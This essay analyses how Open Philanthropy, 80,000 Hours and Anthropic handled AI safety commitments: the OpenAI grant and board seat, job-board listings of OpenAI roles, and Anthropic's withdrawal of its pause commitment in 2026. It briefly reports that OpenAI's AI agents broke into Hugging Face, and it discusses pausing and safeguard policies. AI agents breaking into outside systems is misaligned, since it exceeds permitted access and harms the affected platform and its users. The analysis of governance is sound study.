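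In 2023 another user claimed that the grant had been worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. Someone pointed out that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of OpenAI's 2023 capacity would be less than 0.1% of its capacity in 2027. It is also hard to credit Open Philanthropy with a promise that OpenAI made about two years after Karnofsky left the board.

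In the most cynical account, given by a LessWrong user, OpenAI traded a board seat for money and, more importantly, for moral legitimacy among effective altruists, who might otherwise have publicly opposed it and discouraged talented people from joining. Once OpenAI was rich and famous, the user wrote, it no longer needed them. Another user thought this made Altman out to be unusually scheming and said that people paid too much attention to individuals. The cynical account fits what happened, but so does a more ordinary one in which both sides meant well in 2017 and their interests later diverged. Hoffman's early warning about endorsement applies whatever anyone's motives were. Open Philanthropy could have answered it at the time by stating publicly what OpenAI would have to do to keep its support.

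### The board seat, 2021 to 2023

*A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled the day after the board fired Altman, uses tax filings and archived web pages to establish who had served on the board. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined on 8 September 2021. Karnofsky left that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI issued no press release about his departure, and its website stopped listing him between October and November.

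Loeber assumed that Open Philanthropy had bought a permanent board seat and that Karnofsky had chosen Toner to fill it. A reader objected that the arrangement had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky might have suggested her but couldn't have insisted. On the podcast, Karnofsky described having a seat "for a few years", which supports the reader's objection. So by 2023, Open Philanthropy probably had no formal right to a board seat.

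Three directors left OpenAI's board between January and July 2023, and nobody replaced them. According to a press report that Willison summarized in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the remaining six had been fighting for over a year, partly about whom to appoint. On 17 November, four of the six, including Toner, dismissed Altman. He was back within days, and Toner resigned before the end of the month. Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that she and her colleagues had not been trying to slow OpenAI down.

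One forum user still thought that paying $30 million for the board seat had not been an especially bad decision. The user considered losing the seat the real error, because it "killed all value of this deal". About half the directors had seemed sympathetic to AI safety at the start of 2023, and none did a year later. The user was surprised that nobody had tried harder to keep control of such an important asset, but acknowledged that one seat might never have been enough, since Altman could threaten to take the company elsewhere.

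This criticism is right that a temporary seat was a weak basis for a partnership with an organization that might take decades to reach its goal. The time to ask for a longer term was 2017, when OpenAI depended on donations and Open Philanthropy had the most bargaining power. Open Philanthropy also gave the seat to Karnofsky, who had close personal ties to OpenAI's researchers. It could have anticipated that those ties might force him to leave, even though it couldn't have predicted Anthropic.

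Keeping the seat might not have achieved much, though. In an interview reported by Hetzner (2024), Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She said he had withheld information from the board for years, and that its members had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, a director couldn't count on hearing about even OpenAI's most important decisions. And in November 2023 the directors who wanted Altman out had a majority but couldn't make his removal last. An outside law firm later found that they had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Many forum users blamed the directors mainly for refusing to explain themselves to OpenAI's staff.

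Unlike the safety advocates, Loeber thought Open Philanthropy had too much influence, because Toner and another director advised a governance research centre that it mostly funded, and because it had links to Anthropic, a competitor. He wrote that if firing Altman proved unwise, people should doubt whether such organizations could govern AI in general. Open Philanthropy's reputation therefore suffered with some people in technology because it seemed to control OpenAI, and with some people in AI safety because of its lack of control over the company.

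Opinion was unsettled even among people who followed the matter closely. In one forum thread, a user reported "a sense of doom" about how "this decision" would play out, seeing a substantial probability that it was a major blunder and some chance that it was one of the best decisions ever made. Another user asked whether "this decision" meant the original grant or the use of the board seat to remove Altman. On 18 November, a commenter in the same thread wrote that it still seemed like a good bet, but worried that Altman would start a less cautious company or return and remove the safety-focused directors.

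### The mistake Open Philanthropy did admit

These events were not a public reversal. Open Philanthropy stopped funding OpenAI and Karnofsky left the board, but OpenAI no longer needed donations and Karnofsky had a conflict of interest. These moves could reflect a private loss of faith, but they can also be explained without one. Fowler was therefore demanding that the people responsible lose their influence because of a decision they still defended.

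Open Philanthropy has been much more candid about another mistake. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and that this rate of spending "was too slow". He said it should have expanded earlier and was now trying to catch up. The two main reasons he gave were that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people and that its earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results. He thought it had not changed its mind about such research quickly enough after those results, as advances in AI made the work more useful. He also thought it had probably been too slow to hire staff to work on protecting AI models from theft, despite recognizing early that this mattered.

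This is close to an admission of error in the strict sense. Circumstances had changed, but Berger's complaint was that Open Philanthropy could have noticed sooner. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he reported that technical safety grants had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The organization had published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process so that staff could move faster. Its conduct therefore matched the announcement within a year. The higher spending doesn't prove that the research was good, and Berger had said in 2025 that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out. He also warned that giving to AI work might not rise dramatically in 2026.

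Slow spending was an easy mistake for Berger to admit, because the remedy was to give away more money. Grantees were unlikely to complain, and no former partner had to accept any blame. An admission about OpenAI would have involved Karnofsky's judgment, the confidential business of another organization's board and a company that safety researchers still wanted to influence. Berger's openness about slow spending is to his credit, but it is weak evidence that he would be equally open about the grant.

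He did not mention it in either document. In the 2026 letter, he listed the organization's early support for AI safety, beginning in 2015, among its biggest successes. In 2025, he called Karnofsky's early view of AI and the related investments in building the field "very prescient in hindsight". But Tuna did discuss the OpenAI funding in a Forbes India profile, saying that the couple had backed OpenAI and Anthropic "before it was obvious" that AI labs would make money, and the profile contains no expression of regret.

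Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, the year Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, so he evidently hadn't concluded that backing safety-minded AI companies was a mistake. By late 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, but he and Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

Coefficient Giving also pays for outside scrutiny of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, slightly more than OpenAI received in 2017. An outside investigator has no board vote and depends on the company for access, but it can publish its findings, which Karnofsky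 could not do as a director.

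## 80,000 Hours and jobs at frontier AI companies

In July 2024, 80,000 Hours said it had lost confidence in OpenAI, while Open Philanthropy never said whether it had. By then, 80,000 Hours had stopped listing most OpenAI vacancies on its job board, but it kept some, and critics thought it shouldn't list any jobs at a company it no longer trusted. Whether this partial change was enough depends on what 80,000 Hours had been recommending, and why.

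### The advice before 2024

80,000 Hours gave its earlier advice most fully in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which Benjamin Hilton wrote in June 2023. His overall verdict was "it's complicated". He thought a job at a leading AI company was the best option for some readers and could be very harmful for others. 80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to jobs that also make it more capable, and the 11 who answered held a range of views.

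Hilton's two main reasons to consider jobs at these companies were influence and career capital. Some employees work directly on safety, security or company policy, and he thought any good employee could become part of the company's "conscience" and complain, blow the whistle or resign if something went badly wrong. Career capital means the skills, connections and credentials that help someone do more good later. He thought this was probably the biggest effect of such a job for people early in their careers, who have little impact of any kind when they start.

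The argument from career capital applies equally to jobs unrelated to safety. Hilton warned that speeding up AI in general was probably harmful, and he advised against jobs in marketing, fundraising or making large models more efficient to train, unless the reader felt "awesome" about the company. But he wrote that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm, and he guessed that 80,000 Hours was right to sometimes recommend jobs that might do harm. He added that 80,000 Hours could easily change its mind about this.

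He would not say which company to choose, and said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". A forum user replied that the choice of company seemed important and urged 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated, but the organization answered that it had no confident view. Readers therefore got strong general reasons to consider these companies, but had to decide for themselves which of them deserved their help.

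### Ellen's objection to the job board

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the leading AI companies, had written to 80,000 Hours in May 2023, a month before Hilton's article. He complained that people would look at vacancies on the job board without reading anything else on the website. On the board, 80,000 Hours described the jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems and introduced Anthropic as a safety and research company. The board left out OpenAI's risky past behaviour and the departure of its earlier safety researchers. Ellen asked for a line of warning in the job descriptions themselves.

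He also doubted that some of the jobs had much to do with safety. One was an IT support post at OpenAI that involved looking after Mac computers and audiovisual equipment. Others were for a product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic.

Ellen published his complaint in February 2024, after 80,000 Hours had removed only one of the jobs he had flagged. Hilton replied that 80,000 Hours listed such jobs mainly because working at frontier AI companies could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". He pointed to his article for the full argument.

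A colleague of Hilton's then explained that 80,000 Hours had linked to the article from the companies' entries on the board in June 2023, but had accidentally removed the links a few weeks before Ellen's post. 80,000 Hours had therefore lost its main warning for weeks, apparently without anyone there noticing. This is better evidence for Ellen's objection than anything he had offered, since he had only guessed that more than half the board's users knew little about the companies' history. Ellen suggested a change that would have taken almost no effort, which was to add a link to Hilton's advice on reducing the downsides, placed directly above the button to the job advertisement.

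One commenter asked Ellen whether he would really prefer these companies to have no worried people working on safety. The commenter argued that such people could keep track of what was going on and might influence colleagues over lunch or expose recklessness later. Ellen said his view depended on whether employees would blow the whistle, and that if they weren't doing so already, he didn't see when they would start.

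### What the OpenAI news changed

Three months later, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team left. The company had set up the team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Those who left complained of a lack of support, and OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the 20% of its computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The public also learned that OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it or reveal that the agreements existed. OpenAI ended the practice after an outcry.

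This news weakened both of Hilton's main reasons. The superalignment team had senior leaders and a public promise of resources but still couldn't get what it needed, so a new recruit from a job board could hardly expect more influence. Career capital is also worth less to the safety field if former employees can't talk about what they saw. Because of the agreements, people could no longer assume that earlier employees who left quietly had no complaints.

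80,000 Hours could not have known about secret agreements, but it had less excuse for overlooking the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. In early May 2024, the next version of its article *Should you work at a leading AI company?* changed "lab" to "company" throughout but still described the top companies as reasonably inclined towards safety "as of 2023".

### Arnold's demand and the reply

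On 3 July 2024, Raymond Arnold posted *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* under the name Raemon (2024). It called on 80,000 Hours and similar organizations to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs. He didn't contact them first because, in his experience, private discussion of such matters was "more paralyzing than helpful", a view to which Ellen's year of emails and comments lends some support.

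Arnold accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but he thought they would need to keep their own judgment under pressure and distinguish real safety research from work that mainly improved the company's products. He argued that very few people can do this and that a job board is a poor way to find them. He did not object to long articles that help people think the decision through. He admitted that the case for filling security jobs was plausible, and that OpenAI probably didn't care whether it appeared on the board. He was more concerned about what readers learned from the listing.

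He was sceptical of OpenAI and asked 80,000 Hours to be sceptical too. He wanted OpenAI to earn back trust through actions that required sacrifice. He would have reconsidered if Altman had left, but not if Altman had only apologised.

The head of the job board replied that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and that he had lost confidence in its commitment to preventing an existential catastrophe. Since the news stories about a month earlier, he had limited the board's OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised. He still expected these to be good jobs. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. He also thought safety researchers could do important work, even if they lacked political power inside the company.

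80,000 Hours stated the change openly, but in a comment. If it had told its users about the cut in June, neither Arnold nor the many people who joined the discussion seem to have heard. Users of the job board would have seen fewer OpenAI jobs without learning that the people choosing the jobs had stopped trusting the company.

The head of the job board also wrote that it "used to list roles that seemed more tangentially safety-related". Ellen objected that this understated the old position, and quoted Hilton's remark from five months earlier about non-safety roles. Ellen was right, because an IT support post is not tangential safety research and Hilton had defended such listings on principle. The reply partly disclosed the old policy by mentioning that the board also lists jobs that build career capital. But someone who read only the reply would have thought that 80,000 Hours had tightened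 a safety standard, when it had dropped a category of OpenAI jobs that it had recently defended.

Arnold mainly asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI labelled a job "alignment" when it wasn't really helping. He estimated a 60% chance that one currently advertised alignment researcher job was mostly ordinary capabilities work. The head of the board wouldn't give a probability, but said he didn't expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be straightforward lies. He would reconsider a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety.

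Committing to these conditions in public was a good move because anyone can check them. But they don't fully address Arnold's concern, which was less about silence than about OpenAI publishing research labeled as alignment that mainly improved its products. He also pointed out that OpenAI had just broken a specific written promise to a safety team, so its written descriptions of safety teams deserved less trust.

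The head of the board admitted that the OpenAI entry was badly worded, but he never said that recommending non-safety jobs at the company had been wrong. The entry described OpenAI only as "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work", which several people found far too kind. He said he had posted this while events were still unfolding and had neglected to improve it, "which is my mistake". He changed the wording within days and again about a month later. Arnold called the first change insufficient but an improvement, and thanked him for the second.

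### Does a listing endorse the company?

The head of the job board said that 80,000 Hours doesn't see listing a job as endorsing the organization. A defender argued that a company can do a lot of harm overall while the right person in the right job there does a lot of good. On this view, a listing means only that the job is plausibly one of the best available for somebody, given some reasonable set of beliefs.

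The distinction makes sense, but few people are likely to apply it when reading a job board. 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good, and it told users it had handpicked these jobs. One critic said it didn't matter how 80,000 Hours thought of the board if people who trusted it came away thinking OpenAI was a good place to work. Another user had noticed for years that effective altruists treated the board as a list of high-impact jobs, despite disclaimers.

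80,000 Hours itself has since described the board in similar terms. When it dropped some other kinds of jobs in July 2026, the board's manager wrote in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it had "stopped recommending" them, which implies that it recommends the jobs it lists. He also said that the board had always had a minimum standard of impact, which gave users clarity about what 80,000 Hours considered the best options.

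80,000 Hours cut its OpenAI listings because it trusted the company less, so its opinion of the employer clearly affected which jobs it recommended. If a safety job stayed listed, a user could reasonably infer that 80,000 Hours trusted OpenAI enough to let someone do that job properly. The claim that listing is not endorsement is therefore true only in the sense that 80,000 Hours did not approve of everything OpenAI did.

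Nobody in the discussion knew how many users took a job listing as approval. One commenter thought many did, but said that a survey finding fewer than 10% would be surprising and a reason to reconsider. 80,000 Hours was well placed to run that survey and settle much of the argument.

The same commenter proposed splitting the board in two, with one section for organizations 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and another for jobs that might be valuable despite the employer. Others wanted blunter descriptions. One compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it can't give bad ratings, and drafted an entry that likened working at OpenAI to working at a tobacco company in the hope of making cigarettes less harmful. The first commenter worried that being blunt in public turns small quarrels into large ones, but accepted most of the comparison in a softer draft.

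A more practical objection was that the listings for safety researchers served no purpose. One user argued that OpenAI is the most famous AI company in the world, and that anyone who needs a job board to hear about it is unlikely to be a strong candidate for its safety teams. The user thought the listing would mostly affect undecided people who already knew about the job, by making OpenAI look approved. The user made an exception for security specialists, who might not have thought of applying. A defender of the board conceded that listing the safety jobs had little value, but thought it also did little harm.

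This seems the best argument for Arnold's position, because it holds even if the jobs are good. 80,000 Hours would have given up very little by listing only the security jobs.

One organizer of AI safety groups considered telling people not to rely on 80,000 Hours until it put warnings on its job board, and recommending that other organizers do the same. Another user agreed that the safety community had been far too friendly to OpenAI, but thought this pressure could make 80,000 Hours defend itself instead of thinking aloud. The head of the job board kept answering questions and changed the entry twice, so the pressure evidently didn't stop him from listening.

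### How far the cut matched the reason

80,000 Hours said it made the change because it had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. That reason is consistent with keeping the security jobs, whose value doesn't depend on OpenAI's good intentions, and with dropping jobs in IT support and product work, which mainly help the company succeed.

The safety research jobs are harder to defend. Their value depends on OpenAI giving researchers time and computing power and acting on what they find, which the superalignment team said OpenAI had failed to do. 80,000 Hours could still have been right that a weak safety team is better than none. That is a reason for someone to take the job, but 80,000 Hours was advertising it to people who might not have known what happened to the last team.

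The change also applied only to OpenAI. Ellen counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board in July 2024 and thought Anthropic was competing just as hard to advance AI. Anthropic had no comparable record of broken promises then, so treating it differently was reasonable. But some of the arguments against non-safety jobs at OpenAI applied to every frontier AI company, and 80,000 Hours soon said so in its written advice.

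Arnold's appeal to similar organizations didn't produce a general boycott. In mid-2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which 80,000 Hours does not run, listed an alignment researcher job at OpenAI and labelled it "Direct high impact on an important cause".

### The written advice, 2023 to 2026

80,000 Hours published a thorough revision of its article at the end of August 2024. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024), it had decided on the update in May because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about working for these companies. It also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should. Changed circumstances are a mostly fair reason for the revision, though Ellen had been warning 80,000 Hours for over a year by then.

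The verdict remained "it's complicated", but much of the advice changed. The table compares the original article with the revision and with the article as it stood on 2 September 2026.

| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disadvantage listed | The jobs are very hard to get | They may contribute to AI that causes extreme harm | Unchanged |
| Attitude of the companies | The top three seem reasonably inclined towards safety | Specific concerns about OpenAI; Meta does not acknowledge the risks | Adds OpenAI's attempt to end direct control by its nonprofit |
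| Jobs outside safety | Avoid a few kinds; many junior capabilities jobs are harmless | Avoid nearly all, unless the company's leaders have earned great trust | Unchanged |
| Changing the company from within | A listed advantage | Probably not a major reason to join | Unchanged |
| Career capital | Probably the main effect of an early-career job | Still among the best available, but with several drawbacks | Unchanged |

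The third row shows the largest change. In 2023, 80,000 Hours warned against a short list of jobs. It later wrote that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, probably speed up dangerous technology. It told readers to avoid sales, design, human resources and operations as well as capabilities research, unless they trusted the company enough to feel "awesome" about it. It added that the same commercial pressure will make all these companies behave more alike.

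In the revision, 80,000 Hours also rejected the common excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. It argued that a company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so a successful applicant probably does more of the harmful work than the runner-up would have. It added that high pay can make people stay longer than they think they should.

The written advice went considerably further than the cut to the job board. It comes close to a public reversal on non-safety jobs, with a date and a reason, although 80,000 Hours presented it as an update and kept the same headline verdict. The organization didn't tell readers that it had once recommended many of the jobs it was now warning them about. Someone who took one of those jobs in 2023 would have had to compare the two versions to learn that the advice no longer supported their decision.

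Two readers of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* thought 80,000 Hours was still underestimating how hard it is to change a company from within. One had exposed a bullying manager at a media company at 23 and called it the hardest thing they had ever done. The other had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute and believed managers had then held back a promotion. Both stories support the new warning against joining a company mainly to influence it, though neither is about AI. The revised article scored 57 on the EA Forum, compared with 266 for Arnold's demand, so the criticism probably reached more people than the correction.

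Since then, 80,000 Hours has changed the article only slightly. By September 2026 it had added the dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit, corrected the names of two government institutes and extended its reading list. It had also expanded a disclosure about Karnofsky, whose advice it cites. In May 2024 the disclosure covered only his link to 80,000 Hours' largest funder. It now also covers his marriage to Anthropic's president and her shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

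The companies' safety incidents of 2026 had not changed 80,000 Hours' advice. On 2 September, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) still described the industry "as of summer 2024" and didn't mention the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents or the companies' pauses in training in summer 2026. 80,000 Hours may have needed more than a few weeks to respond to those events. But Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause six months earlier, and the article still cited the policy that had contained that commitment as an example of a responsible company setting a standard for others.

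The article also no longer reflects 80,000 Hours' own forecasts. It says that companies might build transformative AI fairly soon, "potentially in the next few decades", while the job board's manager wrote in July 2026 that it could quite plausibly arrive within five years. If only five years remain, work that speeds up AI by six months removes a tenth of that time, and someone who takes a job for its career capital has fewer years to use it. Both points count against non-safety jobs at these companies, and 80,000 Hours could have made them without judging any particular incident.

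### The decision to focus on advanced AI, March 2025

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as humans. This decision was separate from the one about OpenAI and was unrelated to any loss of trust.

80,000 Hours thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It believed few people were working on the risks and there was still a chance to influence AI before laws and habits became fixed. It planned to keep its old articles online and continue listing jobs outside AI, but with a higher standard for those jobs. It would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. Staff could add a global health job to the board without giving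 up much, but every new article on global health would replace one about AI.

One commenter was convinced that the new work would be valuable but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old 80,000 Hours. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate organization for AI and keep its name for general advice, because nobody could quickly rebuild 13 years of reputation and search traffic. The commenter also said that people who weren't ready to accept one view of the future would have fewer places to go for advice, and that if AGI was five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics working at their best, whether or not they believed the forecast.

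80,000 Hours answered that it had considered a second website and might still create one, but had to decide what to do with the staff and website it already had. The existing website didn't reflect how urgent the organization thought AI was, and it wanted to be honest about that. It saw less of a break with the past than the commenter did, because it had ranked AI first for years.

80,000 Hours hadn't changed its ranking of problems, but people who wanted other advice were losing a service they had relied on. The organization was open about this, named others that could help them, and called the decision a bet that might not succeed. It also said it would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but didn't list any in the announcement.

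The new focus makes 80,000 Hours' advice about AI companies more important, because if it persuades more people to work on AI, more of them will consider the companies that employ so many of the field's researchers. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours gave working at an AI company as an example of a job in which people can do a lot of accidental harm.

### The job board drops senior roles in other causes, July 2026

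In July 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board stopped listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager wrote that AI models released over the previous months had improved faster than he expected. Other causes would become relatively more important if AI progress leveled off, but he now thought that very unlikely. He called the situation "all-hands-on-deck" and believed experienced people would do much more good by working on AI or on dangers that AI makes worse.

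He kept the junior jobs because he hoped that people would learn useful habits there, such as estimating probabilities carefully, and later move to AI. This explanation is honest, but the charities advertising the jobs might object to being sent recruits in the hope that they will leave. It also fits poorly with the forecast, because someone who starts a junior job in 2026 and spends three years learning would have only two left if transformative AI arrived in 2031.

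The manager answered several objections in advance, including that some people are better suited to other causes. He replied that fit usually depends on the type of work, and that every cause needs people in operations, strategy and communications. That is true of many junior jobs but less so of senior jobs, which were the ones he removed. A specialist in malaria control or animal welfare law has spent years acquiring knowledge that would be of little use at an AI safety organization.

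He also pointed out that since the change of focus in 2025, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs, 8% only or mostly on others, and 4% on a balance of the two. These figures suggest that the board won't lose many users. They are weaker evidence of what people want, because 80,000 Hours had raised its standard for other jobs at the start of that period, which left users fewer of them to click on.

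He expected the news to be unwelcome to some users and to organizations that the board had supported for years, and wrote that he was sorry. He also conceded that 80,000 Hours could be wrong, and linked more prominently to three other job boards that cover the dropped causes. 80,000 Hours had been coordinating with all three so that they could keep supporting the organizations it used to help. He had prepared for the effects of the change, but this doesn't show that the charities losing a source of experienced applicants agreed with his reasons.

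## Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a public commitment about its own conduct. This differs from the 80,000 Hours case, because an adviser can change its advice without breaking a promise. Anthropic announced and dated the change and explained it at length, so the reversal was public. The dispute is about whether Anthropic broke a promise or revised a plan that it had always said it would revise.

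### The policy of 2023

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It covered catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological material, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

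A model would count as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model. Before Anthropic could release one, leading experts had to have tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

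Anthropic planned to test for the next level each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger at a sixfold margin before the dangerous point. In the worst case, a model would pass the trigger just after one test and grow fourfold before the next, leaving a margin of 6/4, or 1.5.

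If a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were ready, unless it found the test had been too cautious. It wrote: "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to", because such reasoning could start a race to the bottom. The company could imagine substantially loosening the policy in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development, and only in consultation with governments.

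Anthropic later widened this exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, the second version of the policy (October 2024) let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. From then on the pause depended on what competitors did, but Anthropic put this in a footnote. The opening summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

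### Version 3.0

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 has two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever other companies do. The second set contains the safeguards it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

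| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | No general commitment to pause |
| Other companies' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's | Anthropic may cite them when it justifies going ahead, with its board's approval |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic must define and meet them | Mostly recommendations to the industry |
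| Goals for improving safety | Requirements for training and release | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that "are not hard commitments" |
| Regular public reporting | Test results where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but withdrew its commitment to add stronger ones later, including security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

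Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at no greater cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

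Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. The 2023 policy covered a close race in which nobody's safeguards are ready, but neither of these conditions does, although that is when competition makes it hardest to stop.

### Two explanations for the change

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. As an example of the third, it cited a report by the research organization RAND that calls the highest security standard for AI models "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged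 that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This reason is mainly that circumstances had changed. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025 and took significant responsibility for it, gave a different reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. He didn't think unilateral commitments to pause had ever been a good idea, and he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of making them.

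That comes close to an admission of error, although he admitted only that the commitment was badly designed, not that a promise was broken. It is also less comfortable for Anthropic than the official version, because if the commitment was a mistake from the start, Anthropic spent more than two years getting credit for something that the man who rewrote it thinks it should never have offered.

### Karnofsky's case against stopping alone

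Karnofsky argued that a company that stops alone gives its competitors an advantage. He thought it was wrong to model the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would be better off if all of them held back, so one company's restraint might encourage the others. He expected a pause by Anthropic alone to make it look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also thought a company is more credible in calling for a general slowdown if it is winning.

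A pause might still be worthwhile if it convinced governments of the danger, but Karnofsky doubted that the evidence would be good enough. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thought that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

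Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause, perhaps for years, so it was under enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years.

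He wrote that pausing unilaterally could be right in some circumstances, which he had described in a private document, but he didn't trust himself to specify them well enough for a binding commitment.

The distortion he described is a real problem, but Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the published report that readers can't judge it.

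His argument about competitors assumes that Anthropic will stay more careful than they are. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that caution is not permanent. A developer that drops its restraints to keep up with a reckless one may soon be just as reckless.

### Who had relied on the commitment

Another commenter in the same discussion reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound the company in advance. The commenter had been complaining that Anthropic broke an earlier, vaguer assurance not to push AI capabilities forward. In nearly every conversation, the employees replied that the policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that people should hold Anthropic to.

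A third called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans as a result. People seldom write down why they took a job, but 80,000 Hours cited the policy in its advice on working at AI companies, so some applicants had probably heard of it.

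The evidence that funders relied on the commitment is mixed. One commenter was astonished that early investors had believed Amodei when he told them Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier, but that was a different assurance, and a policy written in 2023 can't have influenced people who invested in 2021. Charitable funders have a better claim to have relied on such commitments. A critic of the policy estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money had gone into plans of this kind, with some organizations testing models for danger and others working out what companies must do if the tests found any. Others thought the estimate too high. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said these plans had taken few people away from full-time technical safety work, and a critic replied with a list of names. If the estimate is even half right, many people spent years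 on plans that depended on companies keeping such commitments or governments enforcing them.

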